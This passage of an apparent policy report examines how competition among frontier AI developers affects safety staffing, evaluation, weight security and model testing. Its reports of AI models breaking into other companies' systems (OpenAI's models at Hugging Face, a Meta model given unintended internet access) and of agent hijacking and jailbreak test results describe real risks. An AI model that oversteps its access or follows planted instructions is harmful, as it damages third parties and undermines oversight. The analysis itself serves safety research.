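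The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Gan, the signatories agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A company that broke its commitments would damage only its reputation. The accord covers the five American developers with the most computing power, so none of them can justify weak controls by citing a large domestic rival that hasn't made the same commitments. It doesn't cover any Chinese developer.

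Anthropic and OpenAI also cooperated after their models found weaknesses in existing cryptographic methods. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Either company could have gained prestige by publishing first, so this was real restraint between close rivals. They did not agree to stop the research, although the US National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to pause it. Because the government was already involved, the case doesn't show what the companies would have done on their own.

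The precautions that have spread tend to be those that slow development only a little. A developer can give evaluators access, commission audits and withhold a dangerous finding while it continues to train its next model. Developers have found it much harder to agree on delays, which help their rivals more than other precautions do.

### One more competitor in other industries

Researchers can't remove a frontier AI developer and watch how the others respond. In other fields, they have come closer to measuring how competition affects quality.

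*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A public archive records these structures along with objective measures of their quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have seemed before its structure was solved. Proteins that seemed more important attracted more competing teams, who finished sooner and produced worse structures.

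Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at teams that were funded to solve many structures and cared less about being first. The quality of these teams' work fell less as the importance of the protein rose, which suggests that racing caused much of the decline. The study shows the effect of a stronger race for priority, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding one team.

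Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the rating of corporate bonds, until Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch gained more ground with those in which it gained less. Where Fitch gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well. Companies pay for their own ratings and prefer high ones, so a third agency gave them another place to take their business.

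English hospitals, by contrast, improved when they faced more competition. Governments rarely close hospitals in tightly contested constituencies, so these areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. Bloom, Propper and colleagues used this in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015) to estimate that one more nearby hospital improved management by 0.4 standard deviations and raised survival after heart attacks. These hospitals could not compete on price, so they had to attract patients by other means.

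The difference probably lies in what customers want and can see. A bond issuer wants a generous rating, while a patient wants to survive. AI customers notice when a model is unreliable or leaks their data, so an extra developer may push the others to do better on both. But competition offers little reward for looking for rare and disastrous failures, because customers can't easily see whether a developer spent enough time on it, and most of the people such a failure would hurt are not the developer's customers.

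### Any rival or one more

Much of the evidence from AI companies concerns the effect of having any rivals, rather than many. Kaplan's argument against unilateral promises applies even if only one competitor refuses to slow down, so it would still apply if a dozen others closed. OpenAI could likewise invoke its exception if just one developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

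Until one developer releases a model with inadequate safeguards, each extra rival makes such a release more likely. Past that point, further rivals add little risk unless they are even less careful. An open-weight model could bring that point early, since its safeguards are easy to bypass.

Anthropic's conditions for a pause are more sensitive to the number of developers. If two developers are equally likely to lead, each leads half the time. Adding a third equal competitor cuts that to a third of the time, so each would meet the conditions for a pause less often, even though the models were just as dangerous. A company a year behind hardly changes these odds, so under this policy it does less harm than a third developer at the frontier.

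## Are safety researchers, outside testers and safety compute spread too thin?

Outside testers are spread too thin. They examine a few American developers closely and most others hardly at all. It is harder to tell whether developers' own safety teams are too small, because there is little public data on them. Each additional model lineage needs its own tests, monitoring and safety case, although all developers can use the same methods and findings.

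### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best public count, puts technical AI safety research at the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, with another 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The author looked for organisations that focus on the safety of advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, then estimated how many people at each do this work. The true total is probably higher, because one reader objected that the count leaves out dozens of organisations, and the author promised to add those the reader listed.

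The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year, which would bring it to roughly 760 by the end of 2026. Another reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30–40% a year. If both rates are right, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher falls by 7–14% a year.

Figures for individual developers are much less reliable. A reader commenting on the same count put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares developers by their publications. It begins with the ranking people in the field generally assume: Anthropic first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind next, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But publications are a poor measure of effort because, as a reader of the paper pointed out, frontier developers rarely publish research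 that makes their models more capable. Counting publications therefore tends to overstate the share of research that goes to safety.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI took about 12%.

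Research made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in its 2025 projection. If that still holds, safety work used about 3.6% of all its compute, or about $350 million in a quarter when compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion. This is a rough estimate based on a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work.

Gan's model of the race assumes a slightly higher share, 5% of all compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where a larger share should come from. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But he assumes that a regulator sets the rule. A developer that unilaterally cut service to its customers would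 lose some of them to rivals, and it would lose more if they had more good alternatives.

After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. OpenAI says the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If that work accounted for half of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, monitoring would cost about $1 billion a year.

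Splitting the industry among more developers does not necessarily raise the total cost of running monitoring. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the compute it covers, five developers pay the same in total as one developer with five times the compute. However, the five developers also have to pay for designing five monitoring systems and employing five teams to investigate their alerts.

### What developers must repeat and what they can share

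Some safety work concerns a particular model at a particular company, so a second developer cannot reuse the result:

- Testers have to run each model to find out what it can do and how it behaves.
- Each developer has to monitor how its own staff and AI agents use unreleased models.
- Each developer has to write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

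Outside testers also have to repeat their checks for each developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research, then updated its review to account for Anthropic's planned changes. The section covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so METR's findings don't show whether a GPT or Gemini model is safe.

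Spending less on each test is a poor way to stretch a budget over more models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model's ability to attack computer systems if they give it too little computing power during the test, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester who divides a fixed budget among five models instead of spending it on one may therefore judge all five to be safer than they are.

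Methods, software and published findings are easier to share. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and evaluators elsewhere use it. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, will use a published standard for evaluators to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has worked with OpenAI on training that discourages deception. Other developers can try the method, but they have to test it on their own models because a method that works on one family of models may fail on another.

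### Forty specialists each or two hundred together

Suppose five developers each have 40 safety specialists, about as many as the estimate for Google DeepMind. At each developer, 25 of them work on testing, monitoring and the safety case. The other 15 are free to develop new safety methods, but such a project needs at least 20 people, so none of the five can run one. A single developer with all 200 specialists and only one model lineage would still need 25 for the routine work, leaving 175, enough for eight projects.

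The difference has two causes. Five lineages need 125 people for the repeated work instead of 25, which uses up 100 specialists. The remaining 75 are in groups too small to do the research. The second problem depends on how large a team must be:

| Smallest useful team | Projects at five separate developers | Projects if the five pool their free staff | Projects at one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
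| 5 people | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| 15 people | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 people | 0 | 3 | 8 |

If *S* specialists are split equally among *n* developers, each developer has *S*/*n* of them. If *f* of those people do work that every developer repeats, and each project needs at least *m* people, each developer can run (*S*/*n* − *f*)/*m* projects, rounded down. A single developer with all *S* specialists could run (*S* − *f*)/*m* projects, also rounded down.

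The example overstates the single developer's advantage, because that developer would serve everybody's customers and have more activity to monitor. If its repeated work took 75 people instead of 25, it could run six projects of 20 people. Five developers could also recover part of the loss without merging by sending their free staff to a joint institute. They could then run three such projects and keep their lineages separate.

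### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model from outside misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside each developer with the same access as employees. But an evaluator inside one company cannot watch another company's training run at the same time.

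In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating the company. The METR team has six people, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

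Before the arrangement began, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close social ties to AI companies. METR acknowledges the social ties. Still, some of its findings have been uncomfortable for Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a METR report in November on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research led to calls for new regulation.

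OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for the others.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
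| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without pay; no published results on internal-only models |
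| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI's four assessors have less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's December statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Hiring more evaluators would not solve the problem of limited access.

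The shortage of people would still matter if every developer gave outside testers access. Placing a team of six at each of ten developers would take 60 specialists. Doing the same at twenty developers would take 120, a fifth of the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Relying on a few testing organisations can also spread mistakes, because a company that tests models for several developers can repeat one faulty set-up at all of them. Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a security test and gave a Meta model unintended internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that Irregular called this the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

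### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Few other organisations could examine many model lineages at once.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in just over two hours of the third quarter. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre can hire, but withdrew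 both amendments.

CAISI does a lot on a budget about an eighth of the British institute's. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. That month it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to earlier partnerships. But the centre, since renamed CAISSI, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. Unpublished tests may help the government and the developer, but other testers cannot build on them and deployers cannot use them to choose a model.

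### Developers that outsiders rarely examine

Developers that invite outside attention receive the most of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. xAI, the fifth large American developer, did not take part, although it has since agreed to government testing.

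Chinese developers receive much less scrutiny of this kind. American and British officials have tested several Chinese models, but testers who only download a model cannot see how its developer trained it or how staff use its unreleased successor. The voluntary federal review that the White House agreed with leading companies in August does little to change this. By Nolan's account, it gives the government up to 30 days with a closed model before release and appears to exclude open-weight models, whoever makes them.

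Concentrating on the leading developers is partly sensible, since dangerous abilities usually appear in their models first. But a model six months behind can have flaws of its own, and a developer cannot recall open weights after someone finds one. If the field's usual ranking is right, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also devote fewer resources to safety, so the models that get the least outside scrutiny may also get the least from their own developers.

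### What separate teams contribute

Dividing specialists among developers also has advantages. Separate teams may try different approaches, although rivals have reasons to choose similar ones. The teams can also check each other's claims, and specialists can leave one developer without leaving the field.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic put models through long simulated conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations to look for behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing tends to miss. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic argued that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any one team to explore. In the tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model. This result is more convincing than one from OpenAI alone, because a competitor helped produce it.

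The exercise supports having at least two capable safety teams, but is weaker evidence for having ten. Two developers can test each other. If there were five, having each test all the others would take 20 exercises, compared with five if each tested only one, and would leave the testers less time for other work. Rivals are also unlikely to show each other their training methods or internal systems, so cross-testing cannot replace embedded evaluators, who can check a developer's claims even if it has no rivals.

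Being able to change employers matters most to researchers who think theirs is being careless. If only one organisation did frontier work, a researcher who resigned would lose access to the models and perhaps a career. Researchers can also move to outside testers such as AISI, the British institute. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who make such moves bring knowledge of a developer's methods to organisations that test models from many developers.

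Developers also compete with outside testers for staff. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. That sum would fund CAISI at its 2026 budget for 500 years. A few acquisitions like that would leave fewer testers who don't work for a developer.

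## What does it take to keep every laboratory secure?

A developer can stop most criminals with good commercial security and strict limits on who can reach its models. Stopping a determined state would take isolated buildings, closely vetted staff and hardware that does not exist yet, and the people working on this do not expect it before 2028. Each laboratory has to make this effort separately, and a thief needs to get into only one of them.

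### What there is to steal

Model weights are the most valuable target. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so copying them unnoticed is hard but possible. She explained that a thief who succeeds has the model without paying for the team, the research or the training. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the thief can also modify the model, for example by stripping out its safeguards, and pass it on.

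Training methods are worth less than a finished model but are harder to guard. A useful idea may fit in one sentence, and researchers take such ideas with them when they change employers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found 44 ways methods could leak, including a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete method.

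Developers also have to control who can use or alter their unreleased models. An intruder who tampers with training data could plant a hidden flaw without stealing anything. The models themselves can also be a threat. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One laboratory's lapse can therefore harm a company that had no part in it.

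### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attackers each is likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
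| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
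| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, strong encryption does little to protect a model's weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but the higher levels are less certain. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible".

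### What the higher levels cost

RAND describes the costs mostly in words rather than figures. SL1 and SL2 consist of good practices that many companies already follow. SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the model weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

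The fullest account of SL5 is a draft standard from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To withstand such an attacker, a developer would have to:

- train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections;
- keep each store of weights inside one building, and move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted physical media;
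- vet and monitor staff, and never leave anyone alone with the most sensitive equipment.

The second requirement could be especially expensive, because it may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The task force also doubts that private vetting is good enough without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting training methods at this level would restrict remote work, travel and communication.

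Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model. RAND wanted more research into how a developer could serve customers from an SL5 system. The task force mainly has in mind a laboratory that earns more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. A developer that depends on customers would find SL5 much harder to afford.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the only published estimate, a rough figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres. An ordinary one-gigawatt data centre already costs about $38 billion on Epoch AI's figures, so it is unclear from Nevo's estimate how much of the money would go on security.

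Developers could share some of the cost of security. The task force's technical group, whose roughly 100 members include security engineers from frontier laboratories, is writing a standard that any developer can use. Nevo proposed that the government own the secure data centres and run them in partnership with industry. Lineages could then stay separate inside a shared building, but one successful attack on it might expose them all.

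### Where developers stand

Developers' published security commitments in 2025 fell far short of the top levels. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. OpenAI committed to no specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Actual security may be better than these commitments, because developers have good reasons not to publish details of their defences.

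Nevo blamed competition for some of the shortfall. A developer puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its rivals do not. It also bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a flaw to exploit in a future war, for example, the developer's peacetime profits are unaffected.

In 2026 the task force was still working towards SL5. It wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse it. Lisa Thiergart, who helped write the standard, said in the talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own machines and laptops, a practice that fails even SL2.

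### Known thefts and leaks

RAND knew of at least one frontier model, and possibly two, that had leaked for good by 2024. It cited reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Toner described three more recent incidents that involved other assets:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how it develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage. He had taken confidential files from Google in 2022 and 2023, many of them about its AI chips.
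- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading American developers.

The Mercor breach shows that one supplier can expose several lineages. The public record is also incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model without breaking in

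A competitor can also copy abilities through the service that a developer sells. Toner stressed that distillation cannot take a whole model, but it can supply training data and let the copier shorten or skip some stages of development. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 grew quickly:

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February |
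| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba, one campaign against Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 151 million | September |

The February figures come from Anthropic, the June figure from Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and the September figure from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two Alibaba totals may overlap.

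The spring campaign used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might use Claude that much, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign. Anthropic instead looks for similar requests across many accounts. Stricter checks will also wrongly block some legitimate customers, as Toner warned.

One developer's defences do little if its rivals are easier to copy. In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency said that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said DeepSeek had distilled 12, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale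 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The later evidence shows the scale of the copying more clearly than how much the copiers gained from it, so it does not settle the disagreement.

### What copying does to independence

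Copying a model gives more people access to its abilities, often with weaker safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that American developers build in. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible, because whoever copies a model chooses which of its answers to train on and has little reason to collect refusals.

Theft of model weights would spread AI capabilities faster. *AI Security Priorities* warns that it could wipe out years of technological advantage and make the race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller, so a theft could make even the victim less careful.

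A thief who builds on stolen weights also inherits every flaw in them. Distillation passes on fewer of them, and distilling from several developers' models may dilute errors that only one of the models makes. But if all the models make the same mistake, the copier will probably learn it too.

Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories diverted customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If so, a company that bought a Chinese model to check Claude's work against a second lineage may sometimes have used Claude to check itself. Anthropic says the diversion exposed sensitive military and government data, which would also make it a security failure for those customers.

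### The weakest-link sum

Suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the breaches are independent. The chance that five laboratories all avoid a breach that year is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the chance that at least one is breached is 23%. With ten laboratories, it is 40%. For *n* laboratories that each have a yearly risk *p*, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, but five laboratories would each need much more security to bring their combined risk back down to that level. Each would have to cut its own risk from 5% to about 1%.

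**Breaches are not independent**, because laboratories use much of the same software, equipment and suppliers. RAND notes that states look for flaws in widely used software because they can exploit one flaw against many targets with little extra effort. Suppose 2 percentage points of each laboratory's 5% annual risk come from a shared weakness that would expose all five. Compared with fully independent risks, the chance of at least one theft falls from 23% to 16%, but the chance that all five lose their weights in the same year rises from almost nothing to 2%.

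**Some laboratories are less secure than others.** If four laboratories each have a 1% risk and the fifth has a 20% risk, the combined risk is again 23%. Halving the risk at the four careful laboratories lowers it only to 22%, while halving it at the fifth lowers it to 14%. A thief who would accept any frontier model will also tend to choose the easiest target, so the least secure laboratory matters even more.

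Models from a developer a year behind the frontier are hardly worth stealing, because a capable rival already has most of what they offer. If only the three developers at the frontier have models worth stealing, and each has a 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 14%. Security at the trailing developers still matters if the leaders share data or methods with them.

### Models that anyone can download

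An open-weight developer doesn't need to protect a model's weights from theft after releasing them. RAND excluded such models from its analysis because guarding particular copies of a public model is pointless. If two of the five laboratories in the example publish their weights, only three still have weights to steal, and the chance of at least one theft drops from 23% to 14%.

This improvement is misleading if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because the sum measures only the risk to the models that remain secret, and anyone can obtain the two published models.

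Open-weight models also reduce what a thief can gain, because anyone can already download a model only some months behind the frontier. A theft would matter most if closed models had gained a dangerous ability in those months that open-weight models still lacked.

A developer that publishes its model weights still needs some security, to protect its unreleased models and to stop anyone from tampering with a model before thousands of users download it.

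### Whether merging leaves less to attack

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the security case for merging developers into a single project. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any one developer and probably access to the government's best security.

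But they saw reasons why these advantages might not be enough. One project would be a more valuable target, so states might attack it sooner, before its defences were ready, and with more effort. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate developers combined. Governments could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

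A reader objected to the point about size, arguing that with the same total resources, a merged project should have less to defend, since it needs to check one set of software libraries instead of three. Hadshar and Davidson replied that resources might not stay the same. They imagined a government merging three laboratories of 100 employees each and expanding the merged project to 1,000 staff to beat China.

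A calculation shows that both sides are right under their own assumptions. Suppose each organisation's security systems have a 5% yearly chance of failing, and each employee with access to the weights has a 0.05% chance of causing a theft.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a theft |
|---|---|
| Three laboratories, 100 people with access at each | 26% |
| One project, 300 people with access | 18% |
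| One project, 1,000 people with access | 42% |
| One project with any number of staff, 50 of them with access | 7% |

The number of people who can access the weights matters more here than the number of employees. Separate laboratories can restrict access too. If each of the three gave access to only 17 people, their combined risk would be about 16%, slightly lower than that of a merged project with 300.

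The reader also disagreed with Hadshar and Davidson about timing. The reader thought an early theft would do less harm because the stolen model would be weaker. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

The reader also argued that better security would discourage China, like other attackers, from stealing model weights. Hadshar and Davidson replied that China is more capable than most attackers and has more to gain, and that a merger might make it more eager to steal. They therefore expected a merger to protect weights better against weaker groups than against China, and left open whether it would make theft less likely overall.

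If merging five laboratories cuts the yearly risk of theft from 23% to 5%, the extra attention from attackers would have to make them more than four times as likely to succeed to cancel the benefit. However, a merged project could be nearly a year ahead of where its members would have been on their own, so losing its model could do more harm. If it did twice as much harm as losing one of theirs, the merger would no longer improve security if the yearly risk of theft rose above about 11%.

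## Do crowded markets move users to cheaper, less-tested models?

Crowded markets move some users to cheaper, less-tested models. These markets include models with little published safety testing, many of which are cheap and readily help with risky tasks. But through 2025 most paid use stayed with closed models from well-known developers, even where much cheaper models scored about as well. The less-tested models seem to attract customers mainly for work in which mistakes matter little, or when stricter models refuse to help.

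### What developers publish before release

Developers usually publish scores for coding, mathematics and science, but they differ widely in how much they publish about their models' dangers. According to CAISI, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results on how well the model could attack computer systems, how well it resisted attackers or how reliably it refused harmful requests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more under their safety policies. However, OpenAI has shortened its testing, and outside testers can examine only a few developers closely.

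A developer's own scores can also make a model look better than it is. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results.

Z.ai was more open about its next model, GLM-5.3, released in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published scores on two tests of hacking ability and spent two weeks on safety checks with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. Anyone could then download the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

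A model may have been tested even if no results were published. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run safety tests on Chinese models since 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part. But the announcement of the 2026 round gave few details, so a foreign company choosing a model would learn little from it.

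### What independent testers found

In September 2025 CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One danger it tested for was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using frontier American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

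CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI is not neutral between countries. The US commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include looking for weaknesses in adversaries' systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. But CAISI has published results that reflect well on Chinese developers.

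In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the attack (emails, calendar events and documents). None of the chosen attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that tailored attacks to each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American models.

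GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on software and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models.

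The comparison of safeguards somewhat favours the American models. CAISI tested them through commercial services, with the developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Z.ai's paid service might refuse more requests. On the other hand, CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals intact, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps with their extra filters switched off, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.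 The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

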